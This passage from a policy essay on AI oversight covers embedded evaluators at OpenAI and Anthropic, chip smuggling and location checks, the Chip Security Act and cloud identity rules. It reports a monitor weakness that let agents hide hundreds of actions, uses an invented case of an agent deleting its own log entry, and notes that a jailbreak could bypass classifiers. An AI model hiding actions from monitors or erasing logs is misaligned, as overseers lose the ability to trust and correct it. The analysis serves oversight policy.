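If governments can't hire enough experts, independent evaluators might do some of the work. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, also piloted a longer arrangement at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but an escort accompanied them and their OpenAI laptops never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

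The evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. No disclosure law would have revealed these weaknesses, because OpenAI didn't know about them. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

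In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic began with METR, announcing the arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

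These terms are much better than those of the OpenAI pilot, but they don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. A middle tier gets less information but can still publish freely. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company that already runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the developer. That seems right, because even an honest consultant would find it hard to write a damning report about a major business partner.

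OpenAI has moved more slowly. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which may be true because the Accord sets a lower standard than Altman's promise.

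Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks whether a company has followed a set of rules, as Illinois will require from 2028, while an evaluator might only test a model. The Accord is voluntary, and AP reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. A signatory could hire a friendly firm to run a narrow test and claim to have kept its pledge.

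Embedded evaluators can see things that no government tester currently sees, and Anthropic's terms should make it hard to suppress a bad result. But these evaluators are a poor substitute for the government's own experts. Anthropic compares its scheme to the way regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, but those inspectors work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas a developer can end its arrangement with METR. The company gets the full findings, while officials may have to wait for the published version and would then need someone who could interpret it.

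There are also few trusted evaluators. METR is working inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI, and is due to review AISI's own incident. If its researchers overlook a problem, two leading developers and a government could all miss it.

### The case for $84 million

IFP argues that Congress should give the American centre at least $84 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million, so the idea also has support on the right. IFP's main reason is that companies are automating more of their own AI research. Capabilities could then improve faster than officials can learn about them, and the government would have to rely on the companies' accounts.

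IFP wants the money to pay for tests of finished models and for centre staff placed inside frontier companies, where they could follow major research projects and internal deployments. The centre would also coordinate outside evaluators and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. In the invented case of the agent that deleted its log entry, a staff member based at the company could have asked for both copies of the logs on the day the engineer compared them, and colleagues at the centre could have rerun the episode.

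The proposed budget would be less than half of what Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in AI safety, which is at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. It would also be roughly what Britain, a much smaller country with fewer frontier developers, already spends on AISI.

The centre would need independence as well as money to be trustworthy, and IFP itself considers autonomy more important than size. A centre with 184 staff but no permanent director and no freedom to publish might produce excellent findings that nobody outside the White House saw. Officials working inside every leading AI company would also know a great deal that a president could use against one of them. Congress could reduce both problems by guaranteeing the centre's independence in the same law that sets its budget. The law could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish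 its results after a set delay, except for details that would help an attacker.

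## Tracking AI chips: smuggling cases and location checks

AISI and its American counterpart can test a model only if someone gives them access. A foreign developer that trained a model on smuggled chips would have good reason to refuse, so officials may have to look for the chips instead. Since 2022, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

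### What US agencies knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia, began in 2023 as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* puts its purchases at up to $13 billion. Megaspeed reportedly served Chinese customers such as Alibaba from its data centres outside China, which was not in itself illegal. US investigators suspect that it also sent restricted chips on to China without permission, which Megaspeed denies. By late November 2026 prosecutors had announced no charges against the company, and no US agency had published a finding that it sent chips to China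 illegally.

Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after the department's monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that one clue was a mismatch between Megaspeed's chip imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centres. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive.

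Some US officials also suspected a Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence. Officials disagreed about the evidence, and the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China denies the accusation.

An obvious next step was to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, Commerce's trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods to a listed company, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. Commerce did not list Megaspeed until November 23, 2026, about 17 months after the inspection.

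In the meantime, Megaspeed apparently kept getting chips. In November 2025 Malaysian trade records showed it had imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 66 days. The records don't show that any of these chips went on to China, but they suggest that a supplier's private "no sell" list is a poor substitute for a government ban, especially if the buyer can use subsidiaries or other sellers.

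### Why the agencies disagreed about acting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he added (Shepardson and Chiacu, *Bessent blames Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*). Commerce, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, leads the committee that decides.

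One explanation for the delay, which unnamed sources gave Axios, is that Lutnick feared escalating the trade war with China, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*. The same sources said Bessent confronted him about Megaspeed in a White House meeting, which Commerce says never happened.

Four people familiar with BIS enforcement told CBS News that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of BIS, had obstructed dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips, and that investigators had started taking cases to the FBI. One source put the number at "50 or 60" and said the cuts followed repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Lutnick's spokesman called the claims that he interfered "completely false".

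The criminal case may also explain part of the delay. In August 2025 Nvidia's top lawyer asked BIS investigators for a meeting and said Kessler had authorised the contact. The investigators declined, and Kessler told them to handle the case by the book. Later that year the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says these events do not show that Nvidia's request caused the transfer or that Nvidia got favourable treatment.

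Megaspeed already knew it was being investigated, because agents had interviewed its chief executive. That weakens one reason for pausing one investigation to protect another, which is that a public listing might alert the suspects. Commerce also did not need to prove a crime. When it finally listed Megaspeed and six others, it cited only a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Unless investigators learned something important in 2026, Commerce could probably have made the same argument a year earlier.

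The government therefore had a warning and had checked it on site, and several agencies wanted to act on it. Better records might have strengthened the case, but they would not have changed who could decide. Avoiding a trade war can be a legitimate reason for restraint. If that was the reason and Commerce had said so, Congress could have questioned it much sooner.

Singapore sought American help in tracing server shipments and got little, according to two unnamed sources cited in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. Megaspeed said Singapore had ended its investigation without acting against the company, but the country's prime minister said on November 24 that investigations were continuing.

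### Super Micro and the scale of smuggling

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of chips. He denies the charges. The case began at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A former law enforcement official told CBS News that investigators usually bring in a partner agency only when they are badly stuck.

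According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell in 2024 to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. If the charges are true, Nvidia was relying for some of its checks on a company whose co-founder was smuggling chips. Singapore's police found another suspected fraud involving Nvidia servers through an anonymous tip. The proposed American rewards for informants are meant to encourage such tips.

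Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. If the chips were all in one place and each performed 10^15 operations a second, they could perform 10^26 operations in about eight days. But they probably went to many buyers, who could not easily combine them for one training run.

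More recent figures cover only parts of the trade. According to Mangalorean, Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors under the current administration.

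Penalties are a poor guide to how many AI chips are smuggled. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over smuggling of chip technology to China in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But $252 million of that came from one case about chipmaking equipment, which leaves at most $168 million for AI chips. Penalties also fall when an agency drops investigations, regardless of how many chips are smuggled.

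### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

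The result is only a maximum distance because almost everything else slows the reply. Cables take indirect routes, network equipment queues messages, and the chip needs time to respond. These delays could make a chip in the next building look 1,000 km away, but nobody can make a distant chip look close. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in less than 26 milliseconds.

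With several servers, each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The CAIS Action Fund says this can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). A signal travels that distance and back in only 0.8 milliseconds, so the method would probably need servers close to the data centre and very good connections. This precision matters most near a border. If a data centre is 100 km from China, a server next door must receive a reply within one millisecond to rule out the chip being in China.

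Delay locates only the machine that answers, which might not be the right chip. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. To prevent this, the chip has to hold a secret cryptographic key. The server sends a new random number for each test, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature against its record for that chip. The computer in Singapore cannot produce the signature itself, and forwarding the number to Shenzhen would add to the delay. The time the chip takes to sign is also part of the measured delay, so slow signing makes the test less precise.

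Someone might defeat the method by copying the key, tampering with the software or taking over the server. A poor connection might make a chip fail even when it is where its owner says it is. A chip might also not answer because it has broken, a smuggler has disconnected it, or its data centre is kept off the internet for security. Officials should therefore treat a failed check as a reason to investigate. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed in a month, BIS would have 1,000 cases to sort through with its existing staff.

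### What inspections add

Inspectors can count chips that are offline, see whether they are installed, and ask who uses them. They can check a random sample rather than every chip. If 10% of the chips are missing, checking 30 gives a 96% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 1% are missing, inspectors would have to check about 300 for a 95% chance.

These calculations assume that inspectors have a complete list of the chips, which Nvidia's inspectors may not have had at Megaspeed. Nvidia told the US government that its inspections had found the hardware where it was supposed to be. But Bloomberg's analysis of trade records suggested that Nvidia's count had left out 50,000 chips that Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, according to Business Today. Nvidia later said it had inspected other warehouses that contained the missing hardware, but would not say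 how many chips they held. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had counted every chip deployed at Megaspeed, as the Observer reports, but outsiders have no way to check this.

An inspection also shows only which chips are present that day. Tom's Hardware reports that some smugglers removed chips from servers after inspectors left. A signal check can be repeated every day at little cost, so the two methods work best together. Both need a shared record of which chips manufacturers and their partners have sold, and to whom.

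### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require such checks for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a version that gives the Commerce secretary a year after enactment to issue final rules. Any advanced data-centre chip that a company exports, or transfers within or between foreign countries, would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it.

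Permitted mechanisms include signal timing, regular inspections or inventories, and statements from a trusted company that it still controls all the chips. Commerce could require different methods for different regions and buyers. It could also require companies to report chips that fail a check or show signs of tampering.

The secretary could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much and other conditions were met, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Having to justify a waiver to Congress is a useful safeguard because the bill gives its main powers to the department that took so long to list Megaspeed. Commerce could still receive a clear report of a diversion and not act on it.

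The House passed its defence bill without comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but the Senate's version included the act. In September Nvidia and its competitor AMD reportedly asked for changes. By December 3 House and Senate leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to include the act in the final package with minimal changes (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the act became law at the end of December with the June deadlines, the final rules would be due at the end of 2027. The new requirement would mostly not apply to the chips Megaspeed already has unless someone moved or resold them.

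### Security, cost and foreign buyers' distrust

Opponents fear that tracking software would give hackers a new way into AI chips. Any program that communicates with an outside server can have flaws, and one flaw could affect every exported chip that ran it. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the software would use the secure channels through which Nvidia's customers already manage their chips, and would not read the chips' workloads. That makes the added risk fairly small, provided independent experts test the software before Commerce requires it.

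Supporters are less convincing on remote shutdown. The CAIS Action Fund says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the June text says only that nothing in it directs the secretary to require them, or to require geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also leaves the secretary's other enforcement powers intact. Commerce could not claim that the act obliged it to demand kill switches, but the act does not stop it from doing so. Congress could settle the matter by prohibiting the secretary from requiring them.

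The group also says that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they had a problem to report, but the June text lets Commerce record the location and current user of every covered chip and require companies to supply the information. That record would be extremely useful to investigators of a company like Megaspeed, and also to a foreign intelligence service that stole it.

Foreign buyers may not trust American assurances. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its complaint is weak evidence of a real flaw. But buyers in other countries might reasonably worry about depending on chips that report to a company under American control, particularly because the act exempts chips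 inside the United States.

Supporters argue that tracking could increase exports because the government would have less need to block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend where it could loosen export controls for chips with these mechanisms. Looser controls would give buyers something in return for accepting tracking, but Commerce would not have to follow its own recommendations.

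Industry groups have also questioned whether tracking is feasible and affordable. They said that the technology was untested at scale and that some data centres have no internet connection. The act allows inspections instead, which addresses the lack of a connection. Nvidia announced on November 30 that foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits. This requirement makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible. The GB300 chips in the Malaysian records cost about $45,000 each, so even $100 per chip for tracking would add about 0.2%. Inspections could cost more, especially for small operators in many countries.

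### What a chip's location reveals about its work

Officials can tell little about what a chip is doing from its location, because the same chips could be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. They could still learn how much computing someone might be able to do. Suppose a register showed 50,000 chips in one Malaysian building, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days, so officials would have reason to question the owner. A company that spread its training over many sites would be harder to notice.

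The register might also give the wrong idea of who benefits from the chips. A Chinese developer could rent the chips in that building over the internet, and they would still pass every location check. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce in October 2025 about reports of Megaspeed's dealings. Cherney notes that those reports described chips in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Even perfect location tracking would not have shown who was using those chips or what they were training.

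To find out how chips are being used, officials would need information such as customer records, network traffic or power consumption. Data-centre operators already measure each chip's power use, and the CAIS Action Fund acknowledges that power patterns could reveal training schedules. This makes the worry that location checks will expand into monitoring of use more serious, because use is the most important question, location alone can't answer it, and some of the data that could help already exists.

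The June text also lets officials extend the rules. Starting two years after enactment, Commerce would have to assess stronger mechanisms every year, including methods to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. It could then require them without a new vote in Congress. Some of these methods might only make tampering harder, but others could involve monitoring what chips do. Congress could limit the first rules to location and inventory, and require a separate law before Commerce collected data on how chips are used.

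Even then, the act would not apply to the American data centres where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work. Commerce would have no tracking data under the act if the invented agent that deleted its log entry ran on chips in Texas. If the chips were in Malaysia, the data would show only that they had stayed in place, not what the agent had done.

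## Identity checks on cloud customers

A Chinese company that can't legally buy an advanced American chip may still be able to rent one. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal was worth about $100 million, and the Indonesian operator reportedly had its Chinese customer before anyone bought the chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, together they could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 50 days. The operator's customer records might have shown who was using the chips, which a location check would not have done.

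*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to verify their customers and report high-risk ones. The checks would apply above a compute threshold, which officials would adjust to cover frontier developers and as few other customers as possible. Renting compute also gives regulators more control than selling chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a chip that has reached the wrong buyer is hard to get back.

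### The January 2024 proposal

Three months later, the Commerce Department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) proposed identity checks with no threshold. The proposal combined two presidential orders. The first, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked someone, and moved to new servers before investigators could trace them. Biden's 2023 order added the training of AI models.

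The proposal covered any American company or individual that provides processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It included free trials, small web servers and proxy services, as well as huge AI clusters. BIS estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending mainly on how many resellers there were. Foreign companies that resold American capacity would have had to make the same checks, and American providers would have had to stop supplying any that didn't.

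Each provider had to collect every customer's name, address, phone number, email address, means and source of payment, and IP addresses used to access the account. It then had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers could use any method that gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They had to keep the records for two years after someone last used or closed the account.

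Providers also had to report foreign customers who rented chips to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report was due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. Signing a contract counted as a transaction, so if a customer signed on April 28 for a run starting in late May, the provider would have to report it to BIS by May 13, before training began. Providers had 30 days if the sale went through a foreign reseller. The report had to include the customer's identity, the expected number of operations, the start and finish dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected its model's weights.

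This would have given officials much faster notice than the quarterly reports BIS proposed for American developers later that year. But BIS had not decided which models would count. It planned to publish the technical conditions later, possibly including a compute threshold, so nobody could tell whether the duty would apply to a few training runs a year or hundreds.

BIS could also have barred a foreign person, or everyone in a particular country, from opening accounts with American providers if it found a pattern of hacking. But providers would have had 180 days to comply, which is far longer than a hacker needs to find another server.

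BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The training-run reports lost their legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The identity checks have a firmer basis, because Trump's 2021 order apparently still stands. A March 2026 notice extending the underlying national emergency still listed the order (Federal Register, 2026).

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

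Commerce returned to the problem with an export control rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will rent out a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across data centres that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, but about five months to perform 10^25.

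| | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters and foreign data centres |
| Whose identity matters | All foreign customers | Companies based in China and other embargoed countries, or owned from there |
| Minimum size | None for identity checks | About 750 H100 chips |
| What triggers government involvement | Large training runs, or a request for records | A licence application |
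| Status | Apparently never final | In force, with comments open until January 19, 2027 |

The new rule would have covered a deal of INF Tech's size. The 2024 proposal would probably have missed it, because an Indonesian operator that owns its chips isn't an American provider. But the new rule applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese customer who rents from a data centre in Virginia.

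The exporter also relies on the data centre to check the final customers. It has to keep records of how the data centre does this and who owns those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. But the exporter never meets the final customers, and both it and the data centre want the sale. Nvidia's own policy is much looser than the rule. Nvidia refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A buyer with 100,000 chips could therefore rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies without losing Nvidia as a supplier.

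It isn't clear that BIS had the authority to issue this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. WilmerHale also notes that BIS said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that Commerce was still reluctant to act.

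The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). If a court decided that BIS lacked the authority without the new law, the duty to keep customer records would probably become invalid along with the licence requirement.

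### What a provider can tell without reading a customer's files

Officials want to know more than a customer's identity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats checking identities, classifying workloads and measuring compute as separate tasks for a provider. The provider can do the last two without opening a customer's files.

Measuring compute is the easiest part, because customers pay for each chip by the hour. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $56 million at $2 an hour. A customer billed for a total of one million chip-hours can't have trained such a model with that provider. The bill shows only the maximum compute the customer could have used, since chips are sometimes idle or waiting for data.

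Hardware and network records give clues about the type of work a customer is doing. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so the traffic between them rises and falls in a regular rhythm for weeks, and little data leaves the cluster. A company answering users' questions usually runs chips in smaller groups, and its outside traffic rises during the day and falls at night. Providers already need much of this information to bill customers and keep their networks running.

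These clues are much less reliable for newer methods. Training a model to reason involves a lot of time generating answers, which looks more like serving customers. With methods like DiLoCo, groups of chips communicate so rarely that the regular pattern of communication between them mostly disappears. Some scientific simulations also run on thousands of closely connected chips and could look like AI training. And a customer who wants to hide a training run can buy a third of the compute from each of three providers, none of which would see a run above the threshold.

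Even a provider that correctly identifies a training run learns the model's size rather than what it can do, and might not know whether the model is learning to translate novels or write malware. The largest developers also own many of their data centres. In those cases the provider and the customer are the same company, so an identity check would give officials no new information.

### Privacy and civil liberties

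The 2024 proposal would have required verification only for foreigners, but providers can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so they would have had to collect the same basic data from Americans. BIS asked whether providers should have to delete data on purely American accounts, but did not propose requiring this. It dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

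Keeping this data for years makes collecting it riskier. If a customer opened an account in 2025 and used it until 2030, the provider would still have their payment details and a record of their IP addresses until 2032. A thief or an investigator could use those records to work out where the customer had been and whom they worked with.

American law gives such records little protection. The Stored Communications Act lets investigators obtain a customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses with a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's prior approval. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no constitutional right to privacy in the records the bank kept about him. The court required a warrant for mobile-phone location history in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), but it called the decision narrow, so cloud customers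 can't rely on it to protect their records.

The proposal also treated people differently based on nationality rather than risk. A doctoral student in Nairobi would have had to prove her identity to rent one small server, while an American could have rented 10,000 chips without verification. Some companies and groups that commented on an earlier version warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. If they did, American officials would know less about them.

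Some cloud customers have good reasons to stay anonymous. A journalist under an authoritarian government might rent an American server to get around censorship, and could be in danger if someone stole the provider's records. Researchers who study malware might choose a different project if they expected to end up on a list. It's hard to know how many people identity checks would deter, because those who are deterred rarely say so.

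One stated purpose of the identity records was to give investigators access to them, and the AI provisions came later. Critics of safety rules often fear the opposite order, in which information collected for safety is later used for general law enforcement. When a provider applied for an exemption from the identity checks, BIS would consider whether it voluntarily helped investigators, which would give companies a financial reason to hand over information they could lawfully withhold. The definition of a dangerous model also included models that could generate misinformation, which could give officials a reason to take an interest in political speech.

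These objections are much stronger against the identity checks than against the training-run reports. A company that spends $56 million on rented chips has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets, but it has little claim to anonymity.

### What bank checks cost and achieve

American banks have had to verify their customers' identities for more than twenty years, and BIS borrowed their term, "Customer Identification Program". Banks' experience suggests that the cost is bearable but proportionally higher for small companies. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 11 banks and found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest.

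The benefits are harder to find. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. This figure understates the value of the rules because it leaves out crimes that the checks deterred and cases that investigators solved with bank records. But American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day, which is too many for anyone to investigate carefully.

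The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated a total cost to cloud companies of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is too wide to be very informative, and it shows that BIS didn't know how many companies would have to comply. BIS expected each check to take about 20 minutes. At that rate, a million checks would keep about 170 people busy full-time for a year.

Criminals can get around bank checks with front companies, and the same trick would work on cloud providers. Five partners who each own 20% of a company would all fall below the 25% ownership threshold, though a provider would still have to identify anyone who exercised substantial control. Some commenters told BIS that malicious users were savvy enough to avoid verification altogether. Evasion is a more serious problem for small accounts than for large ones, because a hacker can rent a server with a stolen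 card, but spending millions of dollars on chips under a false name is much harder.

### Screening a million customers or 500

Suppose a cloud provider has a million customers, 20 of whom are malicious. It screens everyone with a test that catches 90% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The test flags 18 malicious customers and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 in 500 flagged customers is malicious. If each flagged customer takes four hours to investigate, the provider needs about 20 people working full-time for a year.

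Now suppose it screens only its 500 largest customers, five of whom are malicious. The same test flags four or five malicious customers and about five innocent ones. About half the alarms are correct, and one person could investigate them all in a week.

| | Everyone | 500 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customers in the group | 20 | 5 |
| Correct alarms | 18 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 5 |
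| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.2% | 48% |

The narrow screen misses the other 15 malicious customers. Some of them might be using a finished model to break into computers, which takes very few chips, so a high threshold works better against secret training runs than against this kind of misuse. But the broad screen's advantage shrinks if small-time hackers often evade it. If it catches only 30% of malicious customers, it produces 6 correct alarms and still about 10,000 false ones. Police would probably do better to start from a victim's report and ask the provider about one account.

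With a narrow threshold, providers could also treat Americans and foreigners alike. A provider could verify every customer that rents more than, say, 750 advanced chips, and would no longer have to collect identity data from a million people to find out which are foreign.

Requiring a warrant would hinder investigators much less under the narrow screen. To get a warrant, they have to show a judge a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. An alarm that is right about half the time could help them a lot to show this, while one that is right 0.2% of the time barely helps. The requirement would therefore mostly prevent searches of innocent customers. The law would need an exception for emergencies, with a judge reviewing the search afterwards.

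BIS chose a two-year retention period because investigators may not suspect an account until long after an attack, but that doesn't justify keeping the same records on everyone. A provider could delete the extra information it gathered on a flagged customer soon after clearing them, and keep full records for two years only on its largest customers.

Privacy-preserving checks could help with customers who split their work. If a developer rents 10 million chip-hours from each of three providers, it can perform more than 10^26 operations without any one provider noticing. Cryptographic methods would let the providers add up their totals for each customer without showing one another their customer lists, and alert officials only if a total crossed the threshold. BIS's proposal encouraged work on such methods by counting it in favour of providers seeking an exemption. These methods hide innocent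 customers' data but don't make the screening more accurate, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of people would still flag about 10,000 in a million. They also work only if the providers can tell that they share a customer, which they can't do if the developer uses three front companies and nobody has checked who owns them.

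## The 2026 US model reviews and the danger of state misuse

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, released three days earlier. Officials had learned of a possible danger and acted on it within days, which happened in few of the other cases. But they explained the order mainly through unnamed spokespeople, so outsiders still can't tell whether it was necessary.

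### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak, a way around such safeguards, could in principle have given any customer Mythos 5's hacking ability.

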